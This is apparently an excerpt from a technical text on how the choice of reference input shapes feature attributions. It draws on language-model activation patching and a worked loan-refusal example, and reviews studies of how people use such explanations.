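Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turn each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Suppose a model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we want to know why. We could compare the prompt with any of at least five references.

| Reference | What it looks like here | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero embeddings | Every number in the embeddings becomes 0 | Corresponds to no text at all |
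| Padding tokens | The filler that programs add to make texts equally long | Models normally ignore filler, so a prompt made only of filler is unlike anything they have learned from |
| Mask tokens | A marker for a hidden word replaces "Eiffel" and "Tower" | Only suits models that learned to fill in hidden words |
| Neutral prompt | "The building is in" | Somebody has to decide what is neutral |
| Minimally edited prompt | "The Colosseum is in" | Leaves out whatever the two prompts share |

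The first three try to represent absence, using inputs that readers never encounter. The neutral prompt is ordinary language, but it isn't empty, because "The building is in" still leads the model to predict a place, and a model may favour a particular one. With the edited prompt, which isn't meant to be neutral, we can ask why the model answered "Paris" here and "Rome" there. This is a question with a surrogate, like the comparison of two loan applicants. If the person asking has such an alternative in mind, an edited prompt is usually the best choice because both inputs are sentences that the model can handle.

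Even when the input and the reference are both grammatical sentences, the inputs a method evaluates between them may not be. To compare "The cat sits" with "The cats sit", Baseline Shapley also runs the model on "The cat sit". Integrated gradients passes through embeddings halfway between two words, which may not correspond to any word. Martino and Tschiatschek give this as one reason not to assume that FRInGe would work on text.

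### Contrasting two possible next words

One can also keep the prompt unchanged and ask why the model preferred one next word to another. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, use the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which the language model GPT-2 continued with "barking". Ordinary attributions often give most weight to the last word, "from", because it calls for a verb ending in "-ing". But "crying" and "walking" have that ending too. The important word was "dog" when Yin and Neubig asked why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" when they asked why it predicted "barking" rather than "walking".

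One of their methods erases a word by setting its embedding to zero and measures how much the predicted word's score falls. It then subtracts the fall in the score of the foil, the word that the model did not choose. Suppose "barking" scores 8 and "crying" scores 5, and erasing one word gives the following scores.

| Word erased | "Barking" | "Crying" | Fall for "barking" | Fall for "crying" | Contrastive effect |
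|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| "stop" | 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In this example, "stop" supports both verbs equally, so it doesn't help to explain the choice between them.

The calculation above needs both a foil, which is an output, and a reference, which is an input. Here the reference is the prompt with a word erased, which we compare with the original prompt. Changing the foil from "crying" to "walking" changes which outputs we compare, and replacing "dog" with "cat" instead of erasing it changes which inputs we compare. An explanation is therefore incomplete unless it states both the foil and the reference.

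Yin and Neubig tested the idea on sentences where grammar determines which earlier word should matter. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for instance, "teenagers" requires "themselves" and rules out "herself". Across 12 such patterns and two models, contrastive attributions generally matched the expected words better than ordinary ones. In their user study, contrastive attributions helped ten machine learning students predict GPT-2's choices only about 1.5 percentage points more accurately than ordinary ones did.

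### Activation patching step by step

Attributions to words don't reveal where inside a model the difference between two prompts has its effect. Activation patching addresses this by moving part of one run into another. A language model processes a prompt in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, its activations, at every token position. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the procedure with the two landmarks:

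1. Run the original prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations. The model predicts "Paris".
2. Run the altered prompt, "The Colosseum is in". The model predicts "Rome".
3. Run the altered prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. Let the model compute everything after that as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".

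Researchers repeat steps 3 and 4 for other layers, positions and pairs of prompts. The positions in the two prompts have to correspond, which is easier when the prompts differ by only one word, as in "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of". *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) uses this pair and adds the same list of permitted answers to both prompts so that the model's next word will be a meaningful answer.

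A common measure of the output is the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. Here the difference is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, puts such measurements on a common scale:

Share restored = (patched − altered) / (original − altered)

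Suppose the logit difference is 3 for the original prompt, −1 for the altered prompt and 2 after patching. The share restored is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 0.75. A value of 0 means the copied activation had no effect, and a value of 1 means it returned the logit difference to its original value. Values below 0 or above 1 are also possible.

The scale becomes unreliable when the two prompts give nearly the same result. If the difference were 0.2 for the original prompt and 0.1 for the altered one, a patched value of 0.3 would count as 200 percent restored, although the output had barely changed. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* therefore uses only pairs of prompts whose results differ by more than 0.5 and in which the original prompt has a positive score.

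Activation patching compares an input with a reference, but it doesn't divide the difference among the parts. Later layers receive what earlier layers computed, so if patching one activation restores a share of 0.75, patching an activation in another layer might also restore 0.75. A share of 0.75 therefore doesn't mean that one activation contains three-quarters of the model's knowledge about the Eiffel Tower. Likewise, the effects of changing one loan feature at a time didn't add up to the gap between the applicants.

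Its results also depend on the direction of the copying. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, distinguish two directions:

- **Denoising** copies an original activation into the altered run, as in the steps above. It tests whether the activation is sufficient to bring the original behaviour back.
- **Noising** copies an altered activation into the original run. It tests whether the original activation is necessary for the behaviour.

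Suppose two components each detect the Eiffel Tower, and either is enough for the answer "Paris". Denoising one of them fully restores the answer, but noising one has no effect because the other still works. If the model needed both components, noising either would destroy the answer, and denoising only one would not restore it. So a researcher who tried only one direction could conclude that an important component does nothing.

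### What the altered prompt leaves out

Activation patching can only find parts of the model that behave differently on the two prompts. Both prompts here name a famous building and call for its location. A component that detects that a location is needed may have nearly the same activation in both runs, so copying it changes little, even if the model couldn't answer without it. We would need a different altered prompt to find that component, such as "The Eiffel Tower is made of".

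*When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) says that the altered prompt "essentially defines the task". It studies how language models answer multiple-choice questions, using one alteration that swaps the correct answer's symbol, such as its letter, and another that swaps the answer's content. A model has to identify both the correct content and the symbol that belongs to it, and a single kind of alteration could miss one of these steps.

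An alteration can also break the pattern in a prompt's examples without changing the final question. In *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026), the original prompt gives examples of opposites ("Hot → Cold, Big → Small") and then asks for the opposite of "Clean". The altered prompt has "House → Cold, Eagle → Small" but ends with the same question. Copying activations from original prompts into the model's run on the altered prompt can reveal components that help it produce "Dirty" without a consistent pattern to follow. Changing "Clean" to "Fast" instead would have kept the examples the same, and the experiment would have been a search for components that carry the word being asked about.

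A report of such a result should therefore include both prompts, just as a bank should name its reference applicant.

### How much the choice changes the conclusion

Researchers often use patching to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that reproduces a behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) argue that a component's importance depends on both the original and the altered input. They studied three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2. They resampled the prompts 100 times, added random noise of different strengths to create altered inputs, and compared values from an altered prompt with average values.

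Small changes in the data or settings could produce very different circuits. The fast approximations that researchers use caused part of this variation. But importance scores also varied widely from prompt to prompt when Méloux and colleagues computed them exactly, which took too much computation to do for more than one task and one model.

When researchers replace an activation inside a language model, the replacement value serves as the reference, much as a black pixel can for an image model. They can copy the value from a run on an altered prompt, or set the activation to zero, its average over many prompts, or random noise. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect a component to be neutral at that value.

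The size of the effect is clearest in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which looks for backup components that take over when others fail. In its task, GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the right person's name. Replacing components one at a time gives a ranking, and the score below measures how well that ranking places true backups above other components. A random ranking would score 0.5.

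| Replacement value | Score |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 |
| Activation from a random prompt and position | 0.691 |
| Random noise with a realistic average and spread | 0.699 |
| Average activation | 0.753 |

Zeros give a ranking not much better than guessing, while averages give a moderately useful one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proposes an alternative method, which scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with all four values. Part of the sensitivity to the choice of value therefore came from testing components one at a time, which is a poor way to find components that matter only when others are missing.

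Circuits can also depend on the replacement value used to find them. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) finds circuits by giving everything outside the circuit its value from an altered prompt. When those values were replaced with averages, the accuracy of the circuits for the docstring task fell to 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but was still 0.92 in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. A circuit that fails this way isn't necessarily wrong. It explains the difference between two kinds of prompt, but it can't perform the task without the background that those prompts supply.

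Two circuits that look different may still do the same thing. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models for the task of copying a word from earlier in the prompt, varying how common the words were. The circuits differed with the choice of words, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Using different prompts changed which connections were found but did not reveal a different mechanism, so researchers should test a circuit on other prompts before concluding that it is specific to the prompts used to find it.

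Some findings also hold across different replacement values. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that learn from examples in the prompt to add one to every sum, so that 2 + 2 makes 5. Replacing the activations of certain components made the models return to ordinary addition. Accuracy fell to 0 percent on the off-by-one sums and rose to 100 percent on normal sums. This happened whether the replacements were zeros, averages or values from a matching prompt about ordinary addition.

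## Checking that the explanation does not mislead

Researchers found which results about language models depended on a replacement value by repeating the experiment with a different value. A bank can likewise test its explanation of a refusal by recalculating it with other reference applicants. It also needs other checks, because attributions can add up to the right total and still mislead the applicant.

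| Check | Failure it catches | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the attributions | An error in the calculation | The sum differs from the gap between the scores |
| Replace the model's weights with random ones | An explanation that doesn't depend on the model | The attributions hardly change |
| Recalculate with other references | A reason that holds for only one comparison | The main reason changes |
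| Inspect the hybrid inputs | Shares that rest on impossible applicants | Values in one file contradict each other |
| Let an outsider choose the references | A reference picked to hide a feature | The outsider finds other main reasons |

The random-weights check matters mostly for methods that pass signals back through a neural network. According to Sarpong and Commey, two such methods for highlighting images, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed it. Baseline Shapley values are computed directly from the model's scores, so they should normally pass.

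### Recalculating with other references

Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the reference is a fault only if the explanation omits the reference or is presented as the only correct one. Otherwise, explanations that use different references are answers to different questions. This is a fair defence of the method, but an applicant who receives a single letter can't see how another reference would have changed the explanation. The bank should therefore repeat the calculation with every reference it could reasonably have chosen.

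For our declined applicant, the main reason changes from missed payments to debt when B replaces A as the reference. But debt ranks first or second against A, B, C, E and the neutral file at the threshold, so the bank can call it one of the two largest reasons whichever of these references it uses.

It can also work out how much a reference has to change before the order of the reasons does. Against a reference with no missed payments, debt gets 3 points for each percentage point of difference, and missed payments get 40 points plus the reference's debt percentage. The two shares are equal when the reference spends 20 percent of income on debt. Income counts for more than missed payments if the reference has A's debt percentage but earns more than 75 thousand. A spends 30 percent of income on debt and earns 45 thousand, so a small error in A's file would not change the main reason.

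Even a model that only adds up its inputs needs this check. In *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), the shares for such a model changed drastically when 100 random references replaced a reference of zeros.

An early test with credit data appeared in 2018. In *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending*, Modarres and colleagues at Capital One and Columbia University trained a small neural network on applications for home equity credit. They explained its predictions with integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, using three sets of references:

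- **Random:** each value lies anywhere between the feature's minimum and maximum in the data.
- **Decision boundary:** the network gives both outcomes a probability of 50 percent.
- **Closest boundary points:** these are the ten boundary points most similar to the applicant.

The researchers measured how much each applicant's attributions varied within a set of references. For integrated gradients, the standard deviation was 0.002 with random references and 0.001 with either boundary set. For DeepLIFT, it was 0.002 with random references, 0.001 with one boundary set, and 0.000 with the other, the closest points. They also measured entropy, which is higher when the attributions are more even across references. It was highest for the closest points, at 0.192 for integrated gradients and 0.230 for DeepLIFT, compared with about 0.12 for random references. They concluded that changing the reference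 can affect an explanation as much as the applicant's own profile does, and that different applicants may need different references.

The evidence for using the closest points is weaker than it looks, because ten similar references will produce similar attributions whether or not any of them is a sensible comparison. Modarres and colleagues also give the standard deviations to only one significant digit and don't report how often the main reason changed. A more useful finding for lenders is that the network rated both the average applicant and an applicant with no credit history as high risk, so neither would be a suitable reference for explaining a refusal.

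In later experiments with credit data, Bilodeau and colleagues' *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* compared two references for integrated gradients, one with every feature at its average and the other with every feature at its minimum. The minimum generally gave better predictions of how a network responds to small changes, but the predictions from both were often close to guessing. Neither this comparison nor Oliveira e Silva and colleagues' benchmark of Shapley versions, which also used credit data, measures how often the main reasons for a particular bank's applicants would change, so the bank has to test that itself.

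### Applicants who could not exist

To calculate baseline Shapley values, the bank scores files that mix the features of two applicants. Suppose it adds a fourth feature, annual debt payments, which are 16 thousand for the declined applicant and 13.5 thousand for A. One mixed file combines A's income of 45 thousand and A's payments of 13.5 thousand with the declined applicant's debt percentage of 40. No applicant could have this file, because those payments are 30 percent of that income. Of the 16 combinations of the four features, only the 4 that take income, debt percentage and payments from the same person are possible.

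A model fitted to real records has never encountered the other 12, so its scores for them may mean little. Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues make this point in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, where their example is a feature that always equals the product of two others. The consequences are easy to see if we write the loan model in two ways, with P for annual payments in thousands:

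1. Score = 580 + 2I − 2D − M×D
2. Score = 580 + 2I − 200P/I − M×D

For every possible applicant, 100P/I equals D, so both formulas give the same score. Their attributions against A are different.

| Formula | Income | Debt percentage | Annual payments | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −30 | 0 | −70 |
| 2 | −18.2 | −10 | −11.8 | −70 |

One formula gives the debt percentage as the second-largest reason, and the other gives income. No real applicant's record could show which formula is right, because they disagree only about people who can't exist. A lender that trains a neural network gets one of many such formulas, partly by chance.

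*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves this formally, and a proof-checking program has verified the proof. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only that equally good models can rely on the features differently. In the loan example, a ranking that is faithful to each formula must change when the bank switches formulas. To keep the ranking stable, the bank would have to misdescribe one of the formulas or leave income and debt percentage unranked.

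To find the problem, the bank can list the known relations between its features and count the hybrids that break them. Some hybrids break none of these relations but are still implausible, such as a 22-year-old with 15 years of credit history. For these, the bank can measure how far each one is from the nearest real file.

**Grouping** is the simplest remedy. If income, debt percentage and annual payments change together as one feature, the calculation uses only four files, all of them possible. The group gets −40 and missed payments get −70 under both formulas. The explanation is less detailed, however, because the applicant no longer learns whether income or debt mattered more. Nair and colleagues' grouped predictors involve the same trade-off. Features in different groups may also still be correlated.

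**Conditional values** avoid impossible files because they average over people in the data instead of mixing two files. An exact calculation needs a separate distribution for every combination of features, so in practice analysts assume a simple statistical pattern or train a generative model to fill in the missing values. That second model may be wrong. Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues show that duplicate columns also change each feature's share. Suppose income and debt each explain 6 points alone and 24 together, so each gets 12. If the analyst duplicates the debt column, income gets 14 and the two debt columns get 5 each, although every real applicant's score is unchanged.

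Conditional values also replace the named reference with an average over people in the data, so they can't explain why the bank approved A and not this applicant. They suit an auditor better, because if a lender's model uses postcode as a stand-in for race, they can give race a share even though race isn't in the formula.

A reference close to the applicant leaves fewer values to mix. If the two files differ in only one feature, there are no hybrids. But the features they share get no attribution, and there may be no approved file that close. A close reference can also still produce impossible hybrids, because changing the debt percentage without changing the payments creates a contradiction, however small the change.

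For a comparison with one accepted applicant, grouping is usually the best choice, because it keeps the reference and loses only detail.

### References chosen to hide a feature

Customer C and the declined applicant have both missed two payments, so comparing them gives missed payments no share. A bank that didn't want to discuss how it treats missed payments could choose references that are all or mostly like C. If 90 percent were like C and 10 percent like A, the average share of missed payments would be −7, instead of −70 against A alone, and the attributions would still add up correctly.

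*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2022) shows that someone can choose the reference data so that a sensitive feature, such as sex or race, looks less important to a model. The method mainly handles one sensitive feature at a time. It works on Shapley values computed by replacing feature values without accounting for correlations between features, as most methods in the SHAP library do.

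Besides the choice of references, feature encoding and hybrids can make an explanation misleading. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports that the way analysts encode features, for example by sorting a continuous value into bins, can change how important a protected feature appears. Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues cite work in which researchers made explanations look fair by building models that discriminated on realistic files but behaved differently on the unrealistic hybrids that KernelSHAP uses.

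A bank that fixes its rule for choosing references in advance could still choose a rule that favours references like C. Disclosing the rule lets others object to it. Publishing the references instead tells others less, because a list doesn't show how the bank chose them.

The bank should therefore also let an outside auditor recalculate the attributions. An auditor with access to the model and the full records of accepted applicants can draw new references and compare the resulting main reasons. The auditor also needs the original feature values to see whether a different encoding changes the result. A more direct test for discrimination is to change only the sensitive feature in many files and count how many decisions change. This test misses stand-ins for that feature, such as postcode, which need a separate test.

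### Are Shapley values the right calculation?

The Shapley formula is the only one that meets a certain set of conditions. Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues doubt that one of these, additivity, suits explanations. Additivity requires the attributions for a sum of two models to equal the sum of the attributions for each. Kumar and colleagues quote game theorists who call the condition "mathematically convenient". The formula works well for models that add up their inputs, but when a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, it gives every feature the same share, even if one value is much larger than the others.

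With a single reference, two multiplied features get equal credit regardless of their values only if the reference is zero. For example, if the features have values 10 and 1, each gets 5 against the reference (0, 0), which is reasonable because the product would be zero if either feature were zero. Against (2, 1), the first feature gets the whole difference of 8. The tenfold difference between the values may also be meaningless, since it can depend on the units. The objection to equal credit is stronger when both features are on a common scale, such as standard deviations, and the reader expects the more unusual value to count for more.

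They also object that Shapley values average a feature's effect over many hybrids, while people usually explain something by choosing one contrast. In their example, adapted from Lipton, a beetle grows long wings at a certain temperature if it has either of two mutations. If we ask why its wings are longer than another beetle's, temperature is a better answer than either mutation, because neither mutation was necessary.

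Suppose the beetle has both mutations, and the reference beetle has neither and lives at a different temperature. The Shapley shares are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. Temperature ranks first, but the mutations get some credit even though neither was individually necessary. If the reference beetle also has both mutations, temperature gets all the credit. Choosing a reference that matches the question can therefore produce the selective answer people want, but the formula won't produce it from a badly chosen reference.

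An attribution can also mislead people about how to raise their score, whichever reference is used. Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues give the example of the model 2 − (x − 1)², which has its maximum at x = 1. Someone with x = 1 gets a positive attribution compared with the average, and also compared with a reference at x = 0. They might conclude that raising x further would help, but it would lower the score. The attribution correctly describes the difference from the reference, but not the effect of changing x further.

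### Credit for features that could not have changed the result

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use logic to find the smallest sets of features whose values guarantee the model's result, whatever values the other features take. A feature that belongs to no such set is irrelevant. They found that irrelevant features can have nonzero Shapley values and that relevant features can have Shapley values of zero. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no models with any number of features. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) concludes that using Shapley values for explainability is "fundamentally flawed".

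One of Huang and Marques-Silva's examples has three features, each 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is the second feature; otherwise, it is the third. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0, and the first two features guarantee this, so the third is irrelevant. The features' Shapley values compare this output with the average output over all eight possible inputs, but the third feature still gets 1/8.

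Four of the eight inputs have an output of 1. If we use any one of these as a single reference, the third feature gets exactly zero. The 1/8 comes entirely from inputs with the same output as the one being explained. In this example, using a reference with the other outcome removes the problem, and a refused applicant would also want such a reference.

It doesn't disappear in the loan model. With an income of 40 thousand and a debt percentage of 40, the declined applicant can score at most 580, even with no missed payments. Income and debt together therefore guarantee the refusal. No set that leaves out either one does, because a high enough income or a low enough debt percentage would secure approval. By this definition, missed payments are irrelevant to the refusal, yet they get the largest share against A.

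With this income and debt, the applicant would have been refused whatever their payment record, but missed payments still account for most of the difference between the applicant's score and A's. The objection is therefore valid against a letter that calls missed payments the main reason for the refusal without mentioning A, but not against one that says they account for most of the gap between the two scores.

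In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) blame the function that assigns a value to each set of features and propose replacing that function. They no longer blame the Shapley formula itself. They also write that earlier alternatives, including Sundararajan and Najmi's, have "critical limitations". In *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) likewise call baselines inadequate and refer to their other papers for the argument.

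A model from the 2025 paper shows that a single reference can fail the test. With one choice of the model's constants, the output is 1 whenever the first feature is 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is −5 if the second is 0 and 3 if the second is 1. For the input (1, 1), the first feature alone guarantees the output, so the second is irrelevant. The usual average gives the first feature a Shapley value of 0 and the second a value of 1. Against the reference (0, 0), the Shapley values are 2 and 4, so the irrelevant feature still gets more.

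The critics' logical approach also depends on which feature values are permitted, much as a comparison depends on its reference. If we count a set of features only when it guarantees the refusal, the Shapley formula splits the credit equally between income and debt and gives none to missed payments. This assumes income can be 90 thousand or more. If the bank considers only incomes up to 80 thousand, debt and missed payments together also guarantee a refusal, so missed payments become relevant. Their examples also treat all combinations of values as equally likely, including ones that would be rare or impossible in real data.

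### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether attributions can reveal how a model behaves near an input, for example whether slightly more debt would raise or lower the score. They judge a test by its sensitivity, the probability of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and its specificity, the probability of correctly finding it absent. With pure guessing, the two add up to 1. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves that no test using only the output of a complete and linear method can guarantee a sum above 1 for every model in a sufficiently flexible class, such as moderately large neural networks.

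The attribution also depends on the model's behaviour far from the input. We can leave a model unchanged near the declined applicant and change it nearer the reference to give the attribution any value we like. So when debt has a share of −30, the score could either fall or rise as debt increases above 40 percent. Even in a family of very simple models with one feature, the sign of the attribution indicated the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time.

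The experiments used neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all of them. Methods that use only the model's behavior near the input sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but they also failed in many cases.

The theorem covers a single stated reference as long as the reference is far enough from the input. But the theorem concerns what people infer from the attributions, not whether the attributions divide the gap correctly. A bank that says debt accounts for 30 of the 110 points between the applicant and A makes no claim about how the score would change if the debt were slightly higher or lower. To make that claim, the bank should change the debt in the applicant's file and run the file through the model again.

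Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend defining the task and querying the model repeatedly. They calculate that about 20,000 queries would be enough to test whether a model responds to small changes in ten features. The test would raise no false alarms and detect over 90 percent of responses above a set size, provided the model's output can't change too steeply. That many queries is a lot for a large language model but not for a credit model. Checking a single proposed change takes only one query.

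### What to report

Sarpong and Commey present their July 2026 ten-item checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. The table applies the checklist to the comparison with A.

| Item | Entry for the declined applicant |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The loan formula; a score of 500, with 600 needed for approval |
| Features and display | Income in thousands, debt percentage and number of missed payments; signed points, no grouping |
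| Reference | A, an accepted applicant with values of 45, 30 and 0 and a score of 610 |
| Meaning of a missing feature | The feature takes A's value |
| Path or combinations | All eight files, averaged over all six orders |
| Mathematical properties | Completeness and demand monotonicity, but not proportionality |
| Approximation | None; the calculation is exact |
| Sanity check | With weights of 1, −3 and 2 instead of 2, −2 and −1, the shares change from −10, −30 and −70 to −5, −10 and 140 |
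| Faithfulness and stability | Giving the applicant A's values one at a time adds 10, 40 and 80 points; against B, the main reason changes to debt |
| Known problems | Debt percentage depends on income; the shares are not advice |

In their own credit example, which is also invented, they acknowledge a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio and warn that the calculation understates the two features' joint effect. An entry like this is useful because readers could not detect the problem from the attributions alone.

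The checklist is meant for other researchers, so it doesn't cover everything a lender should disclose. The bank should also record whether the reference is real or constructed, whether the model approves it, when the bank set the rule for choosing it, and who has recalculated the result. An auditor needs all of these entries. The applicant needs only the reference, the main reasons, and a warning if a different reference would change those reasons. The letter could say that missed payments account for most of the difference between the applicant's score and the score of an accepted applicant with no missed payments, but that debt would be the main reason if the comparison were with an accepted applicant who had also missed two payments.

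## Testing whether people understand and use the comparison

The bank can check every number in such a letter without learning whether it helps the applicant. That takes experiments with people, and an explanation can help in at least four ways:

- **Liking:** the applicant finds the explanation satisfying.
- **Understanding:** the applicant can correctly predict what the model would do with a changed file.
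- **Deciding:** somebody who works with the model, such as a loan officer, makes better decisions.
- **Contesting:** the applicant can find a wrong value or an unlawful reason and challenge it.

Success in one of these doesn't guarantee success in another. An applicant may like a letter they have misunderstood, and a loan officer may feel more confident without making a better decision.

### Reviewers who saw different references

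The audit that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues published in April 2026 comes closest to testing the reference itself. In it, 37 people, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 reviews of credit, fraud and other risk cases. The screen showed the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values, and short reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". Reviewers decided whether the case was a risk, said how confident they were, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing. The explanations all had the same layout and differed only in the version of the Shapley value used to compute the bars. Some reviews had no explanation.

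The table gives odds ratios for six of the eight versions. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio above 1 means that correct decisions, "clear" ratings or greater confidence were more likely. Accuracy and confidence are compared with reviews without an explanation, and clarity is compared with the average explanation.

| What the case is compared with | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
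| A file of zeros | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| The average file | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Cases with a chosen model output | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |
| Values drawn separately for each feature | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Changed files with another result | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Cases that share some of its values | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but several made reviewers more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily. Clarity is also a poor guide, because the version that reviewers found clearest draws each value separately and so relies heavily on combinations that no real person could have.

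Comparing an applicant with accepted applicants is an example of the third row, which did badly on clarity. But reviewers may have found the bars confusing because the interface described in the paper doesn't name the comparison group. We can't tell from the audit whether naming it would have helped. The audit's accuracy estimates are also imprecise. The 0.79 in the third row has a 95 percent range of roughly 0.54 to 1.15, which is consistent with anything from a substantial loss of accuracy to a small gain. And the participants were reviewing other people's cases, so the results are weak evidence of how someone who has just been refused a loan would respond.

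### Legal experts and the right to contest

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, asked legal experts whether explanations of loan refusals would let a customer contest them under the GDPR. They contacted about thirty specialists, received nine valid questionnaires and held six interviews. The experts played the part of a bank's internal legal consultant. Each saw an overview of which features the model relies on in general, plus two of three kinds of explanation for an individual refusal:

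- **SHAP:** charts of each feature's contribution to the result.
- **DiCE:** a table of changed versions of the customer's file that the model would approve.
- **LORE:** a rule that led to the refusal and another that would have led to approval.

Most of the experts found the explanations hard to understand and said they gave too little information. A small majority thought the DiCE tables would let a customer contest the decision, but they were evenly split on the SHAP charts. One expert said that customers who saw a SHAP chart would at least "know where to further inquire". The experts considered both inadequate for checking whether the decision was lawful and fair. A table of changes can help a customer notice a wrong figure or plan a new application, but it doesn't reveal discrimination.

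Six experts judged DiCE, eight judged SHAP and four judged LORE, so a "small majority" depends on one or two people. The experts' specific complaints are more useful. They wanted plain text instead of plots, and an explanation of how the changed files had been chosen. People could also ask how a reference applicant was chosen.

None of the three explanations compares the customer with a named accepted applicant. The experts also judged whether a customer could contest a refusal, but no customer tried to. A direct test would put a wrong value in some files and count how many people found it.

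### Decisions about loans

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, measured participants' decisions rather than their opinions. The 288 participants, most of whom had little experience of lending, accepted or rejected eight loan applications and earned a bonus for each correct answer. One group had no help, and another saw the model's prediction, its confidence and its general accuracy. Four more groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation: a SHAP chart, a rule, three counterfactual applications or the three most similar earlier applications. The model was right about five of the eight loans.

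Cau and Spano expected the SHAP charts to do best. The odds of a correct decision were about 1.4 times as high with SHAP as without any help, and 1.5 times as high with counterfactuals. Neither difference met their threshold for statistical significance, and the other explanations showed no such effect. Because the comparison group had no help, even a clear result wouldn't have separated the benefit of the explanation from the benefit of the prediction.

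A further analysis separated the loans the model got right from those it got wrong. Counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87, but this effect was smaller by 0.84 when the model was right. If the 0.87 applies to wrong predictions, as the description suggests, nearly all of the benefit came from the three loans the model got wrong, where a reviewer most needs help. Three loans are very few, however, and Cau and Spano treat the analysis as exploratory.

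Participants nevertheless rated the counterfactuals as harder to understand than the SHAP charts. A bank that chose the format people found easier to understand would have picked SHAP, although participants' decisions were at least as accurate with counterfactuals.

The group that saw similar applications came closest to using reference applicants. The screen highlighted the values that differed from the current applicant's and gave the model's prediction for each similar application. But a similar application could have the same result as the current one, and the screen did not show how much each feature contributed to the difference in scores. Eleven participants called these examples easy or quick to use, and eleven said they lacked detail or were hard to trust.

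### Learning from a contrast

The best evidence in favour of contrast comes from a different task. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. For example, the AI suggests pilates for Natalie, who is 62 and wants stronger muscles and more flexibility. A one-sided explanation lists all the reasons for pilates, including its intensity, its benefits and its indoor group setting. The contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, but pilates does more for flexibility.

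The 628 participants whose data the researchers kept answered five questions alone, then fourteen with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The table shows how many of the last five they got right, adjusted for how well they did on the first five.

| Help during the fourteen questions | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
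| Contrast with the participant's own choice, after they had made it | 43% |
| Contrast with the exercise that people would probably choose | 47% |

People learned significantly more from the contrast with a likely choice than from the one-sided explanation, and their decisions during the fourteen questions were no less accurate. The advantage over a random contrast was marginally significant, so the results only suggest that a contrast works better when it matches what people already have in mind.

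The measured gap between the groups with and without help may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20 percent with the AI's help and describe no such rule for the group without it. This doesn't explain the difference between contrastive and one-sided explanations, since the rule applied to people who saw either kind. But the contrastive explanation was also shorter and included what other people tend to choose, so we can't attribute the whole effect to the contrast.

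More importantly for loans, Buçinca and colleagues contrasted two outputs for the same person, in this case two exercises for Natalie. This is like an applicant asking why the bank refused the full loan rather than offering a smaller one. They didn't test a comparison between two people, such as the declined applicant and A. They also measured learning immediately afterwards, but a refused applicant may not need to remember the reasons until they apply again months later.

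### Satisfaction and tested understanding

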